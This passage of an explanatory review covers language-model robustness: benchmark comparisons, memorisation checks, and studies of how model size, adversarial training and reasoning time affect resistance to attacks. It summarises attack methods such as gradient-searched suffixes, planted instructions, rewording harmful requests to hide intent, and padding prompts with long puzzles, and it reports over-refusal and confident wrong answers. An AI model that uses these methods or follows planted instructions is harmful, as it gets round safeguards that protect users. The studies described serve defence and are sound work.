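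The comparison between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is fairer, because the attacks targeted neither. GPT-4 led by 10.8 points on AdvGLUE, but it already led by 8.5 on ordinary items. The odds calculation used for the image classifiers can predict GPT-4's AdvGLUE score from its clean accuracy. GPT-3.5's odds of a right answer fell from 3.8 on ordinary items to 2.1 on AdvGLUE, a factor of about 1.84. Dividing GPT-4's clean odds of 7.1 by the same factor predicts a score of 79.4%, and its actual score was 78.2%. The baseline relies on only one model, but nothing here suggests that GPT-4 was more robust than its general ability would predict. A user with altered text would still have got more right answers from GPT-4.

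The older models do not provide a fuller baseline either, because their GLUE scores do not closely predict their AdvGLUE scores. In the 2021 results, models that scored between 90% and 93% on GLUE ranged from 42% to 61% on AdvGLUE. Taori and colleagues, by contrast, found a close linear relationship between image classifiers' accuracy on standard test sets and their accuracy under natural shifts.

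The same project includes milder changes to film reviews. Common misspellings and extra spaces lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 94.4% to 93.8%, and GPT-3.5's from 88.7% to 87.4%. Loosely rewriting the reviews in the style of the Bible lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 83.1% and GPT-3.5's to 63.1%. GPT-4 did somewhat better on the biblical reviews than the odds calculation predicts from its clean accuracy, which is about 79%. For most businesses, the misspellings are the relevant test, and both models lost little accuracy on it.

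The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy, and this effect is easy to mistake for a difference in robustness. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 a longer description of the task, its accuracy on ordinary QQP items fell from 85% to 61%. This makes ChatGPT's big lead over text-davinci-003 on QQP harder to interpret, because text-davinci-003's 55% error rate may be due more to the prompt than to the attacks. Warning the models about possible attacks left GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE at 78%, while GPT-3.5's fell from 67% to 64% and the share of its answers outside the permitted options rose from 2% to 10%.

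GPT-4's accuracy was 15 to 23 points lower under the new attacks than on AdvGLUE, which is some evidence that AdvGLUE's attacks were out of date by 2023. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 shrank to 4 to 9 points.

However, the team does not mention a human check like the one for AdvGLUE when describing how it made these items. Wrong labels could therefore explain part of the fall. If 40% of the labels on yes-or-no items are wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time will score only 58%. The QQP items made against Alpaca look especially suspicious, because GPT-4 scored 23% on them and GPT-3.5 scored 25%, where guessing gives 50%. Changing one word in a question can easily change whether it means the same as another, as when "guitar" becomes "violin" in "How do I learn the guitar?" Some of these attacks no doubt worked, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

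The programs also found all these attacks by searching for weaknesses in models other than GPT-4. An adaptive attack on GPT-4 itself could have been more effective.

### Successive versions of the same model

Developers also replace models with new versions under the same name. In *Robustness Over Time*, Liu, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that these replacements did not reliably improve robustness. They tested versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen on AdvGLUE questions and on altered instructions from another collection. The newest models included GPT-4o from November 2024 and Qwen3.

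The paper concludes that no upgraded model was more robust than its predecessor. Its abstract more cautiously says that updates do not *consistently* improve robustness, and that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were incrementally more robust overall. That fits with *DecodingTrust*, which compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and not with later versions of GPT-4.

Many of the declines are hard to interpret as a loss of robustness. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 got only 18.9% of ordinary film reviews right, compared with 87.4% and 74.2% for the other two versions. Guessing would get about half right. Liu and colleagues found in the outputs that this version often ignored the required answer format. The Llama models had a similar problem on QNLI, where their answers conveyed the intended meaning but did not use the exact label.

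Most of GPT-4's decline on MNLI also appeared on ordinary items. With a few worked examples in the prompt, the earliest version got 87.1% right and the latest 68.5%. With altered instructions, the figures were 87.7% and 65.2%.

These failures still matter in practice, because a program that expects the word "positive" will break if a new version replies with a sentence, even a correct one. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 every week in early 2024 and saw such a change in February, when OpenAI moved the general model name from the June 2023 version to the January 2024 one. Anyone whose software used the general name got the new version without choosing it. Clean accuracy fell noticeably on three tasks and rose on QQP.

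Training GPT-3.5 to resist jailbreaks may have contributed to its weaker classification. The November 2023 version was the worst of the three at classification and the best at refusing jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues tested whether safety training could have this effect by training a small Qwen2 model on about 20,000 safety examples. Afterwards, it resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on SST-2, QNLI and QQP. This makes the explanation plausible, but a result from one small model isn't enough to establish why GPT-3.5 changed.

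### Scores in 2026

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report recent scores for ANLI, averaged over its three rounds. They tested the same models on MNLI, which has the same format but was not written to fool a model.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 63.6% |
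| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 51.4% |

A RoBERTa model that ANLI's creators trained on their own data scored 56.1% on the same test. Several current models score well above that without such training, but none is close to perfect. ChatGPT's 44.7% in 2023 is not directly comparable because it covers only the third round.

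All the models except Grok had to answer without reasoning first, so these scores probably understate what the models can do in normal use. Grok's scores cover only the first 400 items of each task. The study leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, for which published scores on AdvGLUE and ANLI are hard to find.

Three models in the table score about 89% on MNLI, but their ANLI scores range from 51% to 75%. Accuracy on ordinary items doesn't explain this gap. The models may differ in their resistance to tricks, or in their ability to reason about longer passages, which were chosen for ANLI partly because they are harder. ANLI mixes adversarial examples with hard ones, so a single score can't separate the two abilities.

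### Could the models have memorised the answers?

A model may have memorised the answers to test items that appeared in its training data. ANLI has been public for years, so its items may be among them. AdvGLUE keeps its test answers hidden, but it was made by altering GLUE items whose answers are public. Changing a few words might leave an item similar enough to the original for a model to reproduce the memorised answer.

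The 2023 results allow a rough check for memorisation. The study of ChatGPT used AdvGLUE's public items, and *DecodingTrust* used the hidden ones. If ChatGPT had memorised the public answers, it should have done better on the public items. Averaged over the same five tasks, ChatGPT got about 70% right on the public set, and GPT-3.5, the model behind it, got about 70% right on the hidden set. The prompts and versions differed and the public set is small, so these figures could miss a modest effect. The check also can't detect memorisation of the original GLUE items, which would help equally on both sets.

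Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched for ANLI items in the public training text of OLMo 2, a close relative of the OLMo 3 models they tested. The text contained the passages of 72% of the items from ANLI's first round and 71% from its second, as expected, since the passages come from Wikipedia. But it contained only 1–4% of the longer statements that workers wrote. The search would miss reworded copies, and no such search is possible for models with secret training data.

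Another experiment tested whether models do well on damaged text because they memorized the original. It removed every noun and measured how much of each model's accuracy above guessing remained. A model that falls from 90% to 67%, where guessing gives 33%, keeps 34 of its 57 points, or 60%. The models that answered directly kept 36–72% on MNLI but only 14–29% on ANLI. Models did not keep more of their accuracy on items whose passages were in the training text than on other items.

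Clues in the wording seem to explain the difference. In MNLI, for example, a statement that contains "not" is often a contradiction. A simple program that isn't given the passage gets 54% of MNLI right, but only 42–43% of ANLI. To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026. With the nouns removed, all eight models kept more of their accuracy on the new items written in MNLI's style than on those written to avoid the clues.

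This is a problem for AdvGLUE because more than a third of its test items come from MNLI. A model may answer an altered item correctly without understanding the sentence, because the attack left a clue intact.

With the text intact, all eight models got 93–98% right on the 148 new items that lacked the usual clues. They can evidently do the task without having seen the answers, though nobody wrote those items to fool them. A better test of current models would repeat the ANLI procedure, which Nie and colleagues designed to run for any number of rounds. People would try to fool a 2026 model, and the average number of tries they needed could be compared with the 2019 averages of 3.4 and 6.4.

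## Very hard questions and small changes to easy ones

Other tests separate difficulty from trickery better than ANLI does. Some simply ask very hard questions, and the best scores on three well-known tests of this kind have risen from below 10% to above 70% within two years. Others take a question a model can already answer and change something small, such as a name or an irrelevant detail. Models look weaker on these tests, though many of the results are older.

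### Three hard tests

| Test | Early best score | On the way | Recent score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | about 38% (early 2026) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 98% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (March 2026) | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) and 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

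*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced 2,500 questions that experts wrote in dozens of subjects. Each has a known, checkable answer that a quick internet search won't find. The starting score was low partly because the exam's makers checked the questions' difficulty against leading models before human experts reviewed them, as *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes. This makes the exam somewhat like an adversarially filtered test set. A new model with different weaknesses would gain a few points from that alone, but not 66 points, because it would still have to answer the experts' questions correctly. The latest score, from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), measures the model and its tools together.

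FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved 6 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, and GPT-5.4 Pro later solved 38% of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra. These scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7 in June 2026, according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). With 41 problems left, a score of 98% means that the model solved 40 of them (97.6%).

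The corrections can't account for the whole rise. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 problems. If it had also solved all 12 corrected problems without getting credit for any of them, and none of its 18 successes was among the 7 removed problems, its score would be 30 out of 41, or 73%, still far below 97.6%.

Another worry is that OpenAI's models could have memorised solutions, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. But according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI has and 55% of the 20 it doesn't. Memorisation should produce the opposite pattern.

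Some mathematics is still too hard for models, despite a nearly perfect score on Tier 4. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them unsolved as of August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), with a budget of $300 per problem. AI systems have settled other open problems, so the low score partly reflects the budget and the choice of problems.

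### Who gets the credit on ARC-AGI-3

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are hard for models, but people can solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a player has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out its goal and plan how to reach it. The score depends partly on how many actions the model uses compared with human players. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above ordinary human play.

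Scores also depend heavily on the harness. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports results with two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, a provider adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and summarises the history when it gets long. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter. Its best score with the adapter was 99.9%.

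OpenAI noticed the problem when GPT-5.6 Sol did badly in July 2026. The harness was discarding the model's reasoning after every move and dropping the oldest part of the history once it grew too long, so the model had a list of its recent moves but not the plans behind them. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

For the newer model, however, the way the adapter handles long histories may matter more than keeping the hidden reasoning. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra presumably had little hidden reasoning to keep, yet it scored 96.7% with the adapter and 35.2% with the standard harness.

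Both the model and the harness raised the score. With the same standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The adapter then added about 36 points without any change to the model. News reports often compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two effects. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage had made the same comparison.

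The standard harness suits comparisons between models because it gives every developer's model the same minimal conditions. The adapter is closer to what people get in ChatGPT, where OpenAI turns on the same two features. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, says in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that he accepts general-purpose settings if any customer can use them and testers report them along with the cost. He rules out a harness built for the test.

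The gap also measures robustness, because it shows how much a model's score drops when its working conditions get worse. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives results for two more models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%. The two are almost equal with adapters, but a company that built a poor harness of its own would find a difference of about 20 points between them.

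Even with the same harness, success in these games may not carry over to messier work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the advance impressive but says nobody yet knows how robust the underlying ability is. He expects the model to do best where answers can be verified. Results on games with fixed rules and exam questions with known answers can't establish how robust the ability is.

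### Changing a question the model can already answer

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) instead started from easy questions, turning some of the primary-school word problems in the GSM8K collection into templates whose names and numbers can vary. An invented example shows the main kinds of change. The original question is "Priya buys 3 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many does she have left?"

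| Change | Altered question | Is the mathematics harder? | Effect on the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Tomas buys 3 boxes of 12 and gives away 5 | No | Small |
| Numbers | Priya buys 7 boxes of 16 and gives away 19 | Slightly | Larger fall |
| Extra step | Priya then buys half as many pencils as she has left, rounding down | Yes | Lower and more variable accuracy |
| Irrelevant detail | Four of the pencils are shorter than the others | No | Large fall |

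Changing the names and numbers lowered average accuracy by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 points for a much smaller model. Adding an irrelevant detail lowered it far more, from 17.5 points for o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, to 65.7 points for the small model Phi-3-mini. In the pencil example, a model misled by the detail subtracts the four short pencils.

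Some of these drops in accuracy are weak evidence about robustness, because the change makes the question harder. Mistakes accumulate over steps, as they do in tool use. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will answer 92% of four-step questions correctly but only 85% of eight-step ones. Changing the numbers can also make a question slightly harder, as when 3 × 12 becomes 7 × 16. A fair comparison would use numbers that are equally easy to calculate with.

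Chance also affects these scores, as it did ChatGPT's narrow leads on AdvGLUE. If a model has a 90% chance of getting any version of any question right, its scores on different sets of 100 questions will typically vary by about 3 points either way. So a spread of scores across versions may come from occasional random errors, and doesn't prove that particular names or numbers make the model fail.

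Harder arithmetic and chance do not explain why irrelevant details lower the models' accuracy. *GSM-Symbolic* suggests that the models match patterns from training questions, which contain only the facts needed for the answer. A more charitable explanation is that the models, like schoolchildren, have learned that every number in a mathematics problem is there for a reason. Some children would probably use the irrelevant numbers too. Testing people on the altered questions would show how much of the error is peculiar to models. The cause hardly matters in practice, because invoices, emails and medical records are full of numbers irrelevant to the question.

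Still, these results are from 2024. The models that lost 17.5 to 65.7 points predate all the recent scores in the table of hard tests, so those losses don't describe current systems. The strongest reasoning model in the study lost the least, which gives some reason to expect smaller losses now.

### More right answers and more wrong ones

In *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared models within several families as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions, often with human feedback. They looked at whether errors occur where people expect them, whether models avoid questions they can't answer, and whether rewording a question changes the result.

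Questions that people found easy were generally easier for the models too. But the larger models still made mistakes on some easy questions while solving much harder ones, so users couldn't rely on them completely at any level of difficulty. José Hernández-Orallo, one of the researchers, describes this in Universitat Politècnica de València's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* as a mismatch between where people expect models to fail and where they do. On some tasks, difficulty for people and difficulty for AI systems may be unrelated. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on earlier ARC puzzles, cites findings of no correlation between the two.

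The change in avoidance is more troubling for users. Early models often failed to answer a question, while the larger and more instructable ones much more often gave a plausible wrong answer. People who checked the answers frequently missed these errors on difficult questions. Invented figures for 100 questions show why this can matter more than accuracy:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
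| Older model | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Newer model | 70 | 25 | 5 |

The newer model is much more accurate, but it also makes two and a half times as many errors. If answering a question by hand counts as a loss of 1 and an unnoticed error as a loss of *c*, the older model's user loses 50 + 10*c* and the newer model's user loses 5 + 25*c*. The newer model is therefore the better choice only if *c* is less than 3. That makes it the better model for brainstorming café names but the worse one for calculating drug doses, where an unnoticed error can seriously harm a patient.

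"Less reliable" is arguably a misleading summary of the newer models. They get more questions right, and Zhou and colleagues themselves found that larger and more instructable models coped better with different wordings of the same question, though some sensitivity remained at every level of difficulty. A missing answer isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement either, because a model that skipped half its questions at random would avoid many errors without identifying which questions it was likely to get wrong.

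The evidence that later models share these faults is weaker than the evidence in the original study. In a note that accompanies the paper, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of examples, which they call anecdotal, from o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. These include errors on easy questions and confident attempts at questions beyond the model's ability. The examples show that the faults still existed in late 2024, but not how common they were, since anyone who asks enough questions will find some failures.

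*Humanity's Last Exam* provides more systematic evidence of overconfidence because it also measures *calibration*, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The leading models of early 2025 had low accuracy and poor calibration on the exam, so they were still giving wrong answers with too much confidence. The rise in accuracy to 74.2% means fewer wrong answers, but it doesn't show whether a model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

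### From hard questions to easy ones

There is a good argument that skill at hard questions should make a model steadier on easy ones. A long proof has many small steps, and one bad step can ruin it. If a problem takes 50 steps and the model never repairs a mistake, then solving 97.6% of such problems requires a success rate of about 99.95% per step, so a model that fails one simple step in fifty could not do it.

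The argument's weak point is its assumption about repairs. A model may solve hard problems by making ordinary mistakes and catching them, for example by testing a formula on small numbers. It may skip such checks when a question looks easy. Hard tests also tend to specify the task exactly, whereas much everyday difficulty lies in working out what someone meant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, judges that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to tell what its user wants. This is one commentator's view, and he adds that most feedback on the model has been negative. His assessment is at least a reason not to infer good everyday judgement from a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

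Measurements suggest that models are highly accurate on easy items but still make some errors. On the new, clue-free items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis wrote, each of the eight models made about 3 to 10 mistakes, though the strongest current systems may well do better.

Better scores on hard questions are a reason to expect fewer mistakes on easy ones, though some may remain. Ruling out rare mistakes requires testing the model on many easy questions. If it answers *n* of them without an error, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. A model that answers 300 routine questions correctly could therefore still have an error rate of about 1%, or 100 mistakes in every 10,000 customer enquiries.

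## Experiments that vary model size, training and thinking time

Newer models handle many difficult inputs better, but comparing released models can't show why. A new model often differs from its predecessor in size, training data, safety training and how long it reasons before answering. If it resists attacks better, any of these changes could be the reason. A controlled experiment changes one of these factors and keeps the others fixed.

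In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, Young (2025) had an automated attacker try 100 harmful requests on each of ten models through conversations. Kimi K2 complied with 97% of the requests in at least one conversation, while Kimi K2 Thinking, which reasons before it answers, complied with 42%. Young attributes the difference to reasoning, because the two models share a developer, an architecture and a size. But they are separate releases, and developers normally train a model further to make it reason, so that training may account for part of the gap. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, found that most of nine reasoning models withstood repeated misleading suggestions and social pressure better than ordinary models did, but the extra training may account for part of that difference too.

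### Size on its own

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, isolated the effect of model size more cleanly. They tested ten Pythia models with about 8 million to 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), all trained on the same collection of about 300 billion tokens, or short pieces of text. They also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, but Qwen's developers have published less about how they trained them.

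Howe and colleagues trained the Pythia models on six tasks with two possible answers each: recognising spam emails, positive film reviews, matching passwords, the longer of two words, the more helpful of two conversations, and the more harmless of two conversations. The Qwen2.5 models did four of these tasks and a separate test of refusing harmful requests.

All three attacks add a short, usually meaningless string to the input. One uses random text, while the other two search for text that makes a wrong answer more likely. The strongest uses *gradients*, which are calculated from the model's internals, to work out how each change to the text would affect the answer. The attack success rate here is the share of items that a model got right before the attack and wrong after it, so a weak model's ordinary mistakes don't count.

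Without any defence, larger models were often but not always more robust. On film reviews, the gradient attack succeeded on almost 100% of items against the smallest Pythia model and on less than 20% against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference when the task was to compare word lengths. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

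Size helped most clearly with refusing harmful requests, which each larger Qwen2.5 model resisted better than the next smaller one. However, these models had already had safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the larger ones had learned more from it.

Attackers benefited much more predictably from extra computing power. If κ is the compute an attacker spends and ρ is the success rate, the results roughly follow

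ρ/(1 − ρ) = 10^*b* × κ^*a*

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model and task. The left side is the odds of success. If *a* is 1 and an attack starts with a 2% success rate, spending ten times as much raises the rate to about 17%, and spending 100 times as much raises it to about 67%. Larger models often had a smaller *a*, so extra spending helped the attacker less, but there were exceptions on the spam and word-length tasks.

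### Training on attacks

Adversarial training had a much more consistent effect than size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of a model, added 200 of the attacked items to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary items. They made the attacks stronger from round to round.

On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary items usually stayed the same or improved. The adversarial training also took little compute. On the spam task, an attack that used one millionth of a Pythia model's original training compute succeeded on half the items. After adversarial training that used about ten times as much compute as the attack, the attack succeeded on less than 10%.

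Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more total compute, because each example takes more compute to process in a larger model. Large models that started with an advantage kept it during training but didn't extend it.

In some cases, size also affected how well the protection carried over to new attacks. The training attacks put their text at the end of the input. When testers moved the text to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When testers moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected, whatever its size. Protection against the gradient attack carried over to a weaker search attack about equally well at every size. Training on random text helped small models more than large ones against the gradient attack.

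These results suggest that a large model can learn something a little more general than "ignore strange text at the end". They are weaker evidence that the model would resist an attack that looks quite different.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Risk Under Pressure* that ordinary safety training has less consistent effects. They tested one model, Tulu 3, after each stage of its training, while its size (8 billion parameters) and original training text stayed the same. They also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. The table gives the share of 200 harmful requests for which at least one of ten attempts succeeded.

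| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, before any further training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After training on preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After rewards for answers a program can check | 54% | 79% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

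The 100% rates in the top row are unsurprising, because that version had not yet learned to refuse anything. The later rows show that further training can make a model less safe. Tulu 3 was most robust after training on example answers, and the two later stages undid much of the gain. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that rewarding a model for correct answers to checkable questions may not do enough to encourage refusals when they are needed.

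Extra safety training made Qwen3-4B more robust to rewritten requests and much less robust to the gradient attack. Its developers had trained it on attacks in natural language, whereas gradient attacks tend to produce strange strings of text. This fits the evidence from Pythia that protection depends on how closely a new attack resembles the ones in training. A program judged all the responses and could have made mistakes, but mistakes probably don't fully explain the largest differences in the table.

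### The contest of compute

Attackers and defenders can both improve their results by spending more, so Howe and colleagues examined who gains if both keep doing so. Let *D* be the compute that a defender spends on adversarial training. Let *A* be the compute that an attacker must then spend on one item for a 2% chance of success. For a model of fixed size, a straight line on logarithmic scales describes the trend:

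*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*

Here *k* is a constant and *s* is the slope of the line. If *s* were 1, a defender who doubled *D* would force the attacker to double *A*. The fitted slopes were below 1 for every model size studied. If *s* were 0.5 (an invented value), a defender who increased *D* by a factor of 100 would force the attacker to increase *A* by a factor of only 10. The attacker therefore gains if both sides increase *D* and *A* by the same factor. The slopes were even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

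A larger model can change this, because *k* may grow with size. Suppose a defender switches to a model ten times as large and trains it for the same number of rounds. Each round takes about ten times as much compute, so *D* rises tenfold. Each step of the attack also takes ten times as much, because the attacker must run the larger model too. If the larger model also takes twice as many steps to fool, *A* rises twentyfold, twice as much as *D*, which favors the defender.

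The attacker's advantage shrank as the tested models grew. If this trend continues, attacking a large enough model with adversarial training would take more compute than defending it.

That prediction goes far beyond the data. The largest model that Howe and colleagues trained on attacks had 11.6 billion parameters, while Kimi K2 has a trillion, about 86 times as many (though it uses only 32 billion for each token). Developers of the leading closed models generally don't publish model sizes. The tested models also chose between two answers, whereas current systems write long responses and use tools. The experiment did not include other defences, such as input and output filters, which leading developers probably combine with adversarial training.

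The compute an attacker needs also depends on the method. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the compute needed for attacks to succeed on half of their harmful requests. The gradient attack needed 20 times as much against a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. Most of the increase came from running a model about 15 times as large at each step, although the success rate within ten attempts also fell, from 99% to 73%.

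For ready-made templates, the cost rose only 2.8-fold. This figure includes the cost of judging each response, which doesn't depend on the size of the model under attack, so it probably understates how much more the larger model costs to run. The success rates, which are easier to interpret, fell only from 99% to 94%. An attacker with a good template has little reason to run a gradient search, so a defender can't rely on the rising cost of the most expensive attack.

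Comparing *A* with *D* directly can also mislead, because the defender spends *D* once, on training, while the attacker spends *A* on every item. A spammer who attacks 1,000 emails at the 2% level spends *A* 1,000 times and gets about 20 emails past the filter. Whether the attack is worthwhile depends on the value of those 20 emails, which the fitted slopes don't measure.

### More time to think

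Thinking time is easier to isolate than size, because researchers can make the same model reason for longer without retraining it. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues did this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, and did no adversarial training for the tasks.

In one set of tests, the model had to solve a mathematics problem and ignore a marked passage written by an attacker. The attacker tried to make it answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer. When the attacker's effort was held fixed, the share of responses with the attacker's answer tended towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. Most tests with instructions planted in a web page gave the same result. At very low levels of reasoning, attacks sometimes succeeded more often as reasoning increased, apparently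 because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

A test with human attackers also showed a benefit, but a smaller one. Forty people tried to make o1-preview break rules on content such as extremism and self-harm, without knowing how long the model was set to reason. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five settings and 22.6 at the highest, so the success rate per attempt fell from about 9% to 4%. The averages for the three settings in between were almost identical, from 15.6 to 16.8. Each average is based on only 20 successful attacks, so the test supports a difference between the lowest and highest settings but not a steady improvement from each setting to the next.

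Longer reasoning helped little when the rule was ambiguous. In another test, an automated attacker reworded harmful requests and usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model reasoned. It often removed the sign of bad intent. For example, it might turn a request for help with hiding plagiarism into a general question about how plagiarism detectors work.

The grading program compared the answer with the original harmful request, so it could count an attack as successful even when the model's rules allowed an answer to the new question. Some of these successes may therefore not be failures of the model. Where the rules are unclear, it's hard to see how the model could work out which answer its developer wants just by reasoning more.

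*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 12 open models. The researchers set limits on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens, cutting it off at the limit or prompting the model to continue if it stopped early. With a higher limit, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of the unrelated instructions planted in its input, up from 35%, and protected a secret in about 80% of cases, up from 60%. In the tests with planted instructions, the prompt explicitly told the model not to follow them, so it had a clear rule to apply. Qwen3-8B refused around 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

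However, longer reasoning increases risk if an attacker can read it. If each token has an independent chance *p* of revealing something harmful, the chance that this happens at least once in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. If *p* is one in 10,000, that chance is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. When Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning itself for traces of the planted instructions, one model's robustness fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit on reasoning length rose.

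This drop matters more when a model has to keep a secret than when it has to ignore planted instructions. Writing a password in visible reasoning reveals it, but a model can reason about a planted instruction and still not follow it.

Other experiments cast doubt on how much reasoning contributes to the decision to refuse. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) gave harmful and harmless requests to four open models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning did not help any model both answer fewer harmful requests and reduce *over-refusal*, which means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. It made three models more willing to answer in general and the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, less willing.

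The decision also seemed to come early. A simple program that read each model's internal state at the first token of reasoning could predict whether the model would refuse, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on answers) of 76% to 88%. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The models had at most about 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may make more use of their reasoning. Still, the results show that reasoning that looks like careful weighing of a request can have little influence on the answer.

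Long reasoning can also help attackers. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu et al., 2025) found that a model was less likely to refuse a harmful request if it first had to work through long, harmless puzzles. Fortune (2025) reported that the attack succeeded 27% of the time with minimal reasoning, 51% with reasoning of natural length and at least 80% with very long reasoning.

This is compatible with OpenAI's results, because the model reasons about different things in the two cases. In the mathematics tests, extra reasoning gave the model more chances to notice that it should ignore the marked passage. In the puzzle attack, the attacker fills the reasoning with unrelated material, and Zhao and colleagues found that the model then attends less to the harmful part of the request.

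### Training and reasoning together

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, varied training and reasoning together in models that read images and text. Longer reasoning barely helped one 20-billion-parameter model classify adversarially altered pictures. After the team adversarially trained the part of the model that processes images, longer reasoning helped considerably. One picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model concluded in its reasoning that there was no snout and gave the wrong answer, while the retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times.

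In a related test, McDonald and colleagues compared three models with little, moderate and heavy adversarial training. They told each model to ignore any text in an image, then attacked it with a gradient search. The instruction made the least trained model easier to attack, made little difference to the moderately trained one and made the heavily trained one harder to attack. They ran each condition only twice, and the three models may have differed in other ways. The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence because it involved retraining part of a single model. Both experiments suggest that reasoning can't protect a model from an attack if it has already misread the input.

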